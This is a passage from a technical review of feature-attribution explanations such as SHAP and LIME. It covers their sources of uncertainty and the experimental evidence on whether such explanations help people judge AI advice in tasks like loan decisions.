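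Researchers usually split prediction uncertainty into two parts, as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. The score of 0.80 already expresses some of the aleatoric uncertainty. If the model is calibrated, about 80 in 100 applicants with that score will default. The range from 0.45 to 0.98 is epistemic, and neither the score nor the bars show it.

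If the baseline stays fixed, an unstable prediction always makes the explanation unstable too. With a baseline of 0.50, the second bank's scores must sum to −0.05 in one version and +0.48 in another, so at least one score has to change. The explanation can also be unstable when the prediction is stable. Two of the first bank's versions could both output 0.80, one with scores of +0.20 and +0.10 and the other with +0.05 and +0.25.

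Zhu and colleagues propose withholding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, since the attribution then describes a model that had little training data near the case. In a dataset of glass samples, the test case with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, barium content and refractive index. They also found that SHAP scores tended to change more between near-identical inputs when aleatoric uncertainty was high. With one of their uncertainty measures, this correlation was positive on seven of ten datasets, and on nine after they excluded the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty. It would be odd for a bank to withhold only the explanation, because a model with too little data to justify an explanation also has too little to justify an automatic refusal.

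### Sampling error

*φ-Table* (2025) lists several things that can change an attribution, including the software's random draws, the background sample and the fitted model. The effect of the random draws is the easiest to measure, because the model stays the same.

SHAP software usually can't try every combination of known and unknown features, so it samples some and averages the results. Suppose a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the software averages 100 of them. The standard error of the score is 0.4/√100 = 0.04. A score of 0.10 then has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.18, and another feature's score of 0.07, with the same standard error, has an interval of about −0.01 to 0.15. If the two features are sampled independently, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.057. If the true difference is 0.03, a fresh run would put the two features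 in the wrong order about 30% of the time. To separate them reliably, the software would need nearly 1,400 samples per feature.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and case, each time with a different background sample of 100 rows, the number SHAP's tutorials commonly use. In one example, a model trained on German credit records confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad risk. One run gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

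That example is extreme. With the same type of neural network on the German records, the leading feature kept first place in about 96% of runs. On a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it did so in only 70%, and two runs disagreed about the leading feature in 43% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the background rows reduced that disagreement to 32%. Hwang and colleagues also tried a standard measure of distance between two sets of scores, and by that measure there was almost no cause for concern. The scores had changed only slightly, but many were so close together that slight changes reordered them. The order is the more relevant test because people read these charts as ranked lists.

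Confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations either. Scores varied more for most predictions near 0.5, but on the larger credit dataset several model types gave less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an analyst should run SHAP several times and report the distribution. One of their runs, on 9,000 borrowers, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, five runs would take about five days for all 9,000 borrowers but under a minute for one applicant who asks why the bank refused her.

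### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate sampling error from a single run. They treat the linear formula that LIME and KernelSHAP fit to altered copies of an input as a Bayesian regression, in which the coefficients are unknown quantities with a probability distribution:

1. Assume that the model's output on each altered copy equals the linear formula plus a random error. Copies with more weight in the fit have a smaller expected error.
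2. Start with a vague distribution for the coefficients and the size of the error.
3. Run the model on the copies and update both distributions.
4. Draw many sets of coefficients from the updated distribution, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the draws for each feature.

This range is a 95% credible interval. BayesLIME uses LIME's rule for weighting the copies and BayesSHAP uses KernelSHAP's, so each interval is centred on the score the ordinary method would give. For one defendant in the COMPAS records, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, they were narrow enough to rank the defendant's sex first.

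To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 copies and counted how often they contained the score that the same method gave with 10,000 copies, which served as the true score. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained it in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%. The test therefore shows that a short run can predict the result of a long one, but it would not detect an error that both runs share.

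The intervals also help in choosing how many copies to use. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as many. From a first batch of 200 copies of an image of a handwritten 4, the method estimates how many more it needs to reach a given width. The estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and up to 20,000 for stricter ones, which suggests that a fixed default is too many for some images and too few for others.

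Slack and colleagues prove that the intervals shrink to zero as the number of copies grows, even though other uncertainty remains. The model is fixed throughout, so the intervals leave out uncertainty from the training sample, the training run and the choice among equally accurate models. They also leave out uncertainty from the choice of baseline or neighbourhood, which the analyst makes before the calculation starts. BayesSHAP could therefore give the two banks the same narrow intervals, even though retraining moves one bank's prediction by 0.04 and the other's by 0.53.

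The method also outputs an error term, which measures how badly the linear formula fits. Suppose a model's output is x², the input is x = 0 and the altered copies are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The best straight line is flat, so x scores zero, and with enough copies the interval around zero becomes very narrow. The error term stays large however many copies the software adds. A bank that printed only the interval would leave out the more useful of the two.

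In a study with 31 participants, Slack and colleagues hid the parts of digit images that an explanation had marked as important and asked people to name the digit. Participants misnamed 30.7% of images when the researchers had picked the BayesLIME explanation with the best error term, and 25.7% when they had picked the LIME explanation with the best ordinary measure of fit. Hiding more important parts should cause more mistakes, so the error term seems to be a somewhat better guide to which explanation to keep. The study did not ask participants to interpret an interval.

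### The choice of comparison

Sampling cannot remove the effect of the baseline. Suppose a model lowers its risk estimate by one percentage point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. The exact score for her income is −5 points if she is compared with all applicants, who earn £35,000 on average, but +5 if she is compared with approved applicants, who earn £45,000 on average.

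The width of LIME's neighbourhood similarly affects the scores. If risk falls with income up to £50,000 and then stays level, an applicant earning £52,000 gets a score of zero for income when the altered copies have incomes within £1,000 of hers. If their incomes go as low as £30,000, income counts as lowering her risk.

Instead of drawing background rows at random, SHAP users can summarise the data by a set of cluster averages, a technique called K-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the scores much more stable from run to run. But on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For a decision tree the figure was 89%, against 6% for random rows. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, because a compressed background defines a different quantity. An analyst who chose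 K-means for its repeatable results would therefore get consistent scores, but for a different quantity from the one they meant to measure.

The bank should state which group it compared the applicant with, rather than give this source of variation an error bar. An error bar would wrongly suggest that her income has a true score somewhere between −5 and +5.

### Limited training data

The effect of retraining on the scores depends partly on the amount of data. Hwang and colleagues compared how much the scores changed when they retrained the model and when they reran SHAP. Retraining usually changed the scores more on their two smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, while rerunning SHAP usually changed them more on the two larger ones, which had about 45,000 rows each.

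How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the explanation is for. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inquiry. An auditor studies the trained model, which is fully available, while a scientist studies the process that produced the data, which the trained model only estimates. Marx and colleagues therefore try to explain the model that would predict best if data were unlimited. Their method returns a range that should contain that model's score with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

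They illustrate this with an image of a handwritten 2 and neural networks trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of digits. For each network they computed a SHAP score for every pixel and the range of plausible scores. The ranges shrank quickly as the training set grew, and were negligible by 10,000 images. An ordinary saliency map would not have shown the user this difference in uncertainty, because a network trained on ten images produces a map just as readily as one trained on a thousand.

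Marx and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the range:

- **Frequentist:** find all the models whose error on the data is close enough to the lowest achievable, and report the smallest and largest score among them. In practice the software searches for the extremes by training models to fit the data and to push the score up or down at the same time.
- **Bayesian:** start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and update it with the data. Then draw many models from the result and report the middle 95% of their scores.
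- **Conformal:** draw a model from the prior, use it to generate artificial outcomes for the real inputs, train a new model on them and see how far its scores are from those of the model that generated them. After many repetitions, the typical distance gives the width of the range.

Nobody knows the best possible digit classifier, so Marx and colleagues tested the ranges on artificial data. They generated outcomes from 100 linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and gave each method 100 examples per model. They compared the results with those of a naive method, which refits the model to subsamples of the data and reports the spread.

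| Method | Ranges that contain the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The failure of the naive method matters most in practice because refitting is the obvious thing to try. The data contain little information about how to divide the credit between the two correlated features. In an ordinary regression, the standard error of each of their weights would be 1/√(100(1 − 0.99²)), or about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the third feature. Marx and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so pulls the weights of near-duplicate features towards each other. The refitted models probably all made a similar mistake, which the spread between them can't reveal.

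The frequentist ranges are about four times as wide as the Bayesian and conformal ones, so they are likely to contain the true score but are often too wide to be useful. The Bayesian ranges depend on the prior being right. When Marx and colleagues drew the true weights from a distribution centred on 1 instead of the 0 that the prior assumed, the Bayesian ranges' coverage fell from 95% to 75%, while the conformal ranges still covered the true score 99% of the time. The digit ranges came from the conformal method, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to choose a meaningful prior for a neural network's weights. So the shrinking ranges are good evidence that more data made the explanations more certain, but weaker evidence that any particular range has the right width.

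The conformal ranges were conclusive for only some real datasets. In a dataset of cars' fuel consumption, engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important. In a protein dataset, the ranges overlapped so much that Marx and colleagues could not rank the features.

Work on such intervals is still at an early stage. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) claims that no method existed for calculating confidence intervals for two common summaries of a feature's overall importance, its average absolute and average squared SHAP value. This claim is too strong for the first summary, because *But Are You Sure?* had already given ranges for it, though they required either a prior or a fairly simple class of models. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals that separate robust scores from fragile ones for a single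 prediction. It compares them with the variation in scores when the model is retrained on random resamples of the original data (bootstrap samples). Given the result for the naive method, agreement with retraining is a useful check but does not prove that the intervals cover the true score.

### Equally accurate models

More data doesn't always settle which model is best. In the earlier example where every customer with an overdraft also had a credit card, a model that used the overdraft could make the same predictions as one that used the card, so more records of the same kind would not favour either model. For a customer with both products, the interventional scores for the overdraft and the card would be 0.5 and 0 in the first model, and 0 and 0.5 in the second.

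Models that perform about equally well can differ in how much importance they give a feature. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Leo Breiman introduced the term in 2001, and in 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed measuring how much a feature's importance varies across a class of such models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical performance gave conflicting explanations of the same decision. Even the sign of a feature's score can differ between models.

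Training a neural network involves several random choices. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied three of them separately. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets. The networks in one pool differed only in their starting weights, those in another only in the order of the training data, and those in a third only in the pattern of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool. For pairs of these networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they counted how many top-ranked features the two shared.

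On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the least overlap. The differences between the three sources were smaller for images. Having more equally good networks did not mean that their explanations differed more. Different starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. A bank therefore can't judge how arbitrary its chart is by counting the models that would have performed as well. Apicella and colleagues also warn that different attributions don't prove that two networks work differently inside.

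They suggest controlling the sources of randomness to make explanations reproducible. Fixing the starting weights would do that and help an auditor who needs to recreate a chart. But the chart would be no less arbitrary, because the bank would be using the same arbitrary starting weights every time.

A defender can reply that none of this is uncertainty about the decision the applicant received, because the bank used one model and a faithful chart describes that model correctly whatever another would have done. For an audit, this is right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that the explanation may be perfectly faithful but objects that it then describes "one arbitrary member" of a set of equally good models. The objection applies when the applicant treats the chart as information about herself. If half the equally accurate models would refuse her because of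 her overdraft and half because of her card, "the bank refused you because of your overdraft" is true of the bank's software but gives her little information about her finances.

Reporting this variation as an average over many models with an interval can hide how the scores are related. In the overdraft and card example, the two scores always sum to 0.5, so when one is high the other is low. If each were reported as 0.25 with a range from 0 to 0.5, a reader could wrongly conclude that both products might matter a great deal, or that neither might. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* makes a related criticism of methods that reduce several explanations to uncertainty around one average. It describes Dong and Rudin's alternative, variable importance clouds, which plot the importance of all the features together for each good model and so show these trade-offs.

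### Explaining the uncertainty

The methods above put intervals around the scores. Uncertainty attribution instead explains a prediction's uncertainty by giving each feature a share of it. A doctor could use it to decide which measurement to repeat. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one approach, which Bley and colleagues developed. This approach computes an attribution for each of several versions of a model and measures how much each feature's score varies.

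Suppose the second bank has three versions of its model, each with a baseline of 0.50.

| | Existing debt | Late payments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| Version 2 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| Version 3 | +0.36 | +0.12 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.0364 | 0.0009 | 0.0484 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is about how to treat her debt, so the bank should look for more past customers with similar debts. The ordinary chart did not show this. A feature can be important to both the prediction and its uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues give the example of an unusually large house. Its size raises the predicted price and also makes it less certain, because the model was trained on few houses like it.

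The two variances add up to 0.0373, which is less than the output's variance of 0.0484. This approach leaves out the rest, which arises because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. The sum can also exceed the output's variance. For example, if one version gives scores of +0.20 and +0.10 and another gives +0.05 and +0.25, with both outputting 0.80, the prediction has no uncertainty, but both features still get a positive share.

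Schiller and colleagues tested the approach on a neural network that rates wines from 11 chemical measurements and on another that recognises handwritten digits. They created the different versions by randomly switching off parts of each network, and scored the results on eight metrics. On the wine data, Integrated Gradients and two other methods that work backwards through the network did better than SHAP and LIME on most metrics. When they repeated the calculation with new random seeds, each of these three methods ranked the features almost the same way as before (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), while the correlation was about 0.01 for SHAP and 0.12 for LIME. They also changed one measurement to an extreme value and checked whether it moved up the ranking of contributions to the uncertainty. It did with the three methods, but it moved down on average with SHAP and LIME.

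The researchers expected this. The approach requires an attribution method without randomness of its own, and they included SHAP and LIME partly to test whether the measures would detect violations of this requirement. SHAP draws new samples for each version of the model, so part of the variation between versions is sampling error rather than model uncertainty. One of the eight measures, which checks whether similar inputs get similar results, failed to detect the problem and gave SHAP the best score.

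The results for digits were less encouraging. When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, which should have made those patches a source of uncertainty, the patches moved down the ranking with every method. They could not tell whether the attributions or the test was at fault. Two measures meant to capture the same property, whether uncertainty in the model reaches the right features, were almost uncorrelated. With most measures, which individual cases had good explanations also depended on the attribution method. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, and they describe their experiments as illustrations, since they covered only two datasets and one family of methods. Researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell when an uncertainty attribution is right.

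### Precise answers to the wrong question

An interval describes how far a score might be from its target, so it is only as useful as the target. In the earlier suppressor example, the exact SHAP value of X₂ is +3, although X₂ is pure noise. BayesSHAP would converge on +3 with enough samples. So would the methods in *But Are You Sure?* with enough data, because the best possible model uses X₂ to cancel the noise in X₁. For a doctor who wants to know whether X₂ is linked to the disease, a narrow interval around +3 would be worse than no interval, because it would make a false link look well established.

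Marx and colleagues warn that their ranges generally have no causal meaning, but they hope the ranges will help people tell spurious correlations from meaningful ones. That hope is realistic for patterns that arose by chance in a small sample, because such patterns produce wide ranges, but not for something like the source tag on the horse photographs. If the tag appears on a fifth of all horse pictures in the population, the best predictor for that population uses it, and more data will only narrow the range around the tag's score.

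The loan applicant who asks whether a higher income would help has the same difficulty. The models in Bilodeau's proof have identical scores but respond to a higher income in opposite ways. The scores have no sampling error, so an interval around them would not show this disagreement.

A wide interval is useful even when the score doesn't measure what the loan officer wants to know, because it keeps the officer from ranking 0.10 above 0.07. The score does measure how this model's output for this applicant differs from its average, so a developer who wants to know that can use a narrow interval.

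## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

An attribution that credits the wrong features and leaves out uncertainty might still help a loan officer make better decisions. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by running experiments, mostly online with members of the public who are paid a small amount. On average, explanations have added little to the benefit of the AI's advice, and in some experiments they made people more likely to follow the advice when it was wrong.

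### Separating the explanation from the advice

To test whether attribution charts help its staff, a bank needs to assign staff at random to three groups. One group judges loan applications unaided, another also sees the model's prediction, and the third sees the prediction and a SHAP chart. Suppose the groups get 65%, 75% and 76% of the applications right. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the chart added one more. Without the second group, researchers would credit the chart with all 11 points, and even a chart of random numbers could appear to help if it were shown with accurate predictions.

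The bank should also test how accurate the model is on its own. If it gets 80% right, the bank would make fewer mistakes by leaving the staff out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the model alone did better than people using it in eight earlier studies of explanations, four of which appear below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanation |
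|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% right | 87% right | 75% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Predicting income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

In these studies, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. Because people could have got the best score by blindly following every recommendation, the studies provide little evidence about whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes.

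Accuracy can also stay the same while people's behaviour changes. In the invented figures below, a model gives advice on 100 loan applications and is right on 80 of them.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

The explanation makes the staff agree with the model more often, but they also reject fewer of its mistakes, which their review is meant to catch. A study that measured only agreement might report the increase as a gain in trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on appropriate reliance, therefore excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. The 22 remaining papers tested explanations and other aids. Seven found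 that the aid improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made it worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, divided 288 people judging loan applications into six groups. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's advice, and each of the other four saw the advice with a different kind of explanation, one of which was SHAP scores. Everyone practised on eight applications, learning the right answer each time, and then judged eight more without feedback. SHAP scores did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated effect was positive, but its p-value of 0.035 missed the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups also found no significant differences.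 Participants nevertheless ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, which suggests that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

### Following wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people had a real chance of improving on it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The explanations for the reviews were a form of attribution that highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, while those for the logic questions were written justifications. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

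People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who co-wrote the study, had also led the LIME paper, written in the hope that explanations would help people judge when to trust a prediction.

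A pilot study with 150 people suggests how highlighting can mislead. If a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the software highlights only the praise as its reason for predicting "positive", a reader may stop before the complaint. Highlighting the evidence for both answers in different colours made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but their overall results were slightly worse than with one-sided highlighting. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

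In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for psychological reasons why people follow wrong advice. They asked 200 people to say whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and showed SHAP explanations to about half of them. The AI model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce mistakes that a person could recognise. They counted how often participants switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one.

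The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it transparent tended to adopt fewer wrong answers, other things being equal. But they also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with adopting more wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects for correct advice. They conclude that transparency can encourage overreliance, meaning that people follow the AI even when it is wrong.

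Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, so the explanations probably caused the difference in perceived transparency. The experiment gives weaker support to the parts of this account that involve trust and a sense of responsibility, because the researchers only measured these, using a questionnaire after the tasks. Someone who had already accepted most of the AI's answers might call it competent to justify having done so. A stronger test would change people's sense of responsibility directly, for example by telling some of them that they would have to defend their answers.

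### Spotting an unusual case

Explanations might help more with large errors, which a person with common sense should be able to correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its coefficients, while for others it was a black box. The model used either two features or all eight, but its predictions for the apartments in the study were the same, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers had presented the model.

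In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged ten ordinary apartments and then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its output. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did on the ordinary apartments, even though its estimates there were better than people's own. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than those who could not.

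The later experiments suggest that information overload was one reason people who saw the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared when a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, apparently because people occupied with the coefficients had been overlooking the number of bathrooms. In an unplanned reanalysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst.

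For a linear model, a list of coefficients is close to a post-hoc attribution, though not the same thing. The result also raises doubts about Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models, because people missed this model's errors even though it was fully transparent. It complicates Hatherley and colleagues' defence of explanations as practical aids too, because people became better at predicting the model's output without making better use of it. The finding about mistakes comes from one kind of error, in two apartments that were always shown last, so it shows that transparency can make a mistake harder to notice but not how often this happens.

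### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) replied to such results by arguing that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have no reason to check the AI's advice, but an explanation that makes checking easier could reduce overreliance.

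Cau and Spano's payments show how little participants can gain by checking the AI's advice. They paid about £9 an hour, plus 12p for each loan that a participant classified correctly. If a participant thinks the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and careful checking would always reveal the mistake, then checking is worth an average of 3p per loan, which the participant earns in 12 seconds at the hourly rate. If reading the chart and comparing it with the application takes longer than that, accepting the advice is sensible. A loan officer has more at stake but may also have less time to check, because other applicants are waiting.

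Vasconcelos tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. The last study adapted a method that psychologists use to put a price on mental effort to measure how much people valued different explanations. Explanations reduced overreliance in some of the conditions.

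*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* suggests how little effort people may put into reading explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an attribution, as a bar chart, as text or as highlighting in the student's record. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

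Spillner and colleagues do not blame this on laziness. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across cases, people took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, although people may have hurried through the easy cases. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. But this improvement includes the effect of the AI's advice, which was right 73% of the time, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped.

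The cost-benefit theory is convincing for mazes, because a person can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. It gives less reason to expect that explanations will help a loan officer. Nothing in an application shows whether the applicant will default, and neither does a chart of how the model arrived at 34%. Attributions can still make some mistakes easy to find. If one of the longest bars stands for two late payments, and the applicant has receipts showing that she paid on time, the officer can see that the prediction depends on a false record. An experiment on attributions should therefore include both errors of this kind and errors that the chart doesn't help the officer detect, and report the results separately.

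### Deciding when to hand over a task

Attributions may also help people recognise their own limits. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals could either make a prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices. In the other, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants first studied SHAP plots of how each feature affected the AI's predictions overall and three examples, while the others received no explanation.

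Those who had seen the plots judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often, and chose better which tasks to delegate. They improved mainly when the plots showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, an officer who sees that the model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer, which she had thought unimportant, may wonder whether she judges new customers badly. The explanations reduced overconfidence but did not change how people solved the tasks they kept.

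This is a real benefit, but it differs from the one designers usually promise for a chart attached to a single decision. The explanations described the model as a whole, and participants learned from them once, before the work began. Participants could not see the AI's prediction before deciding whether to delegate, so the experiments did not test whether they could recognise a wrong prediction. Lower confidence helps only when the person is worse at the task than the AI.

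### The pooled results

Experiments differ in their tasks, their participants and the accuracy of their AI, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. An early one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered only nine articles. It found that explainable AI improved people's performance, but found no effect of adding explanations to AI predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles containing 33 studies. It included only experiments in which each participant worked under one condition, and measured performance by the share of yes/no decisions that people got right.

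Each result is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual participants' accuracy varies.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

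If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with advice and an explanation does better than about 70% of people without support. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people with only the advice. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Converting the effects into percentage points requires assumptions about the experiment. If each participant makes eight decisions and people are right 70% of the time, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 points. An effect of 0.52 then equals about 8 points, and an effect of 0.09 equals about 1.5 points, or roughly one more correct decision in every 70. If the estimate were secure, a defender could fairly argue that even the smaller gain is worth having, because a bank makes many thousands of decisions and its software produces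 the charts at little cost.

Haag's check on study quality casts doubt on the benefit of adding explanations to advice. He rated each study for risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. In low-risk studies, explanations added 0.05 to the effect of advice, which is not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14). The increase was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall increase falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. By contrast, the benefit of advice with explanation over no support was, if anything, larger in studies with a lower risk of bias.

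An effect this small helps explain why single experiments disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,900 people in each. Cau and Spano had about 48 per group, and Matschak and colleagues had about 100. A null result from a study of that size doesn't rule out a small benefit, and a significant result probably overstates the size of the benefit.

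Averages can also hide large differences between settings. Haag estimates that about half of the variation in the results on explanations reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Five unusual results account for most of those differences, but removing them hardly changes the average, which is then 0.10. Because the measure is accuracy alone, an average near zero could mean that explanations change nothing or, as Bansal and colleagues found, that they help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong.

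### Comparing types of explanation

Feature attributions have the largest average effect in Haag's comparison of explanation types, but the comparison doesn't show that they work better than the other types. Compared with advice alone, the average effect is 0.11 for attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for explanations by similar examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect for attributions is statistically significant, because its estimate is more precise.

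The estimate for attributions is 0.13 standard deviations higher than the estimate for counterfactuals. The two intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 0.25 on either side of that difference, so attributions could be slightly worse than counterfactuals or more than a third of a standard deviation better. Haag's own test for differences between the three types gives p = 0.49. The data are too imprecise to support his conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, because they do not rule out a difference large enough to matter. Different studies also used different tasks, so a type could do well only because researchers tested it on tasks that suited it.

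Haag thinks how well an explanation matches the task matters more than its type. For example, a description of how the input could have been different may help people trying to learn how a system works but be of no use to people sorting images quickly. This idea fits the mixed results, but his meta-analysis did not measure how well explanations matched tasks.

### Learning from feedback

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied a stricter standard by comparing people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combinations did worse, and explanations did not change this. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. Haag's results are compatible with these findings because his comparisons are different. In the study of student dropout, for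 instance, participants did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues grouped the results by whether people had feedback and explanations. The figures below show how much better or worse people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone, again in standard deviations.

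| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. Someone who sees the same feature at the top of the chart in several cases where the AI was wrong could learn to distrust predictions that depend on it. Without feedback, the chart may only make the advice more persuasive.

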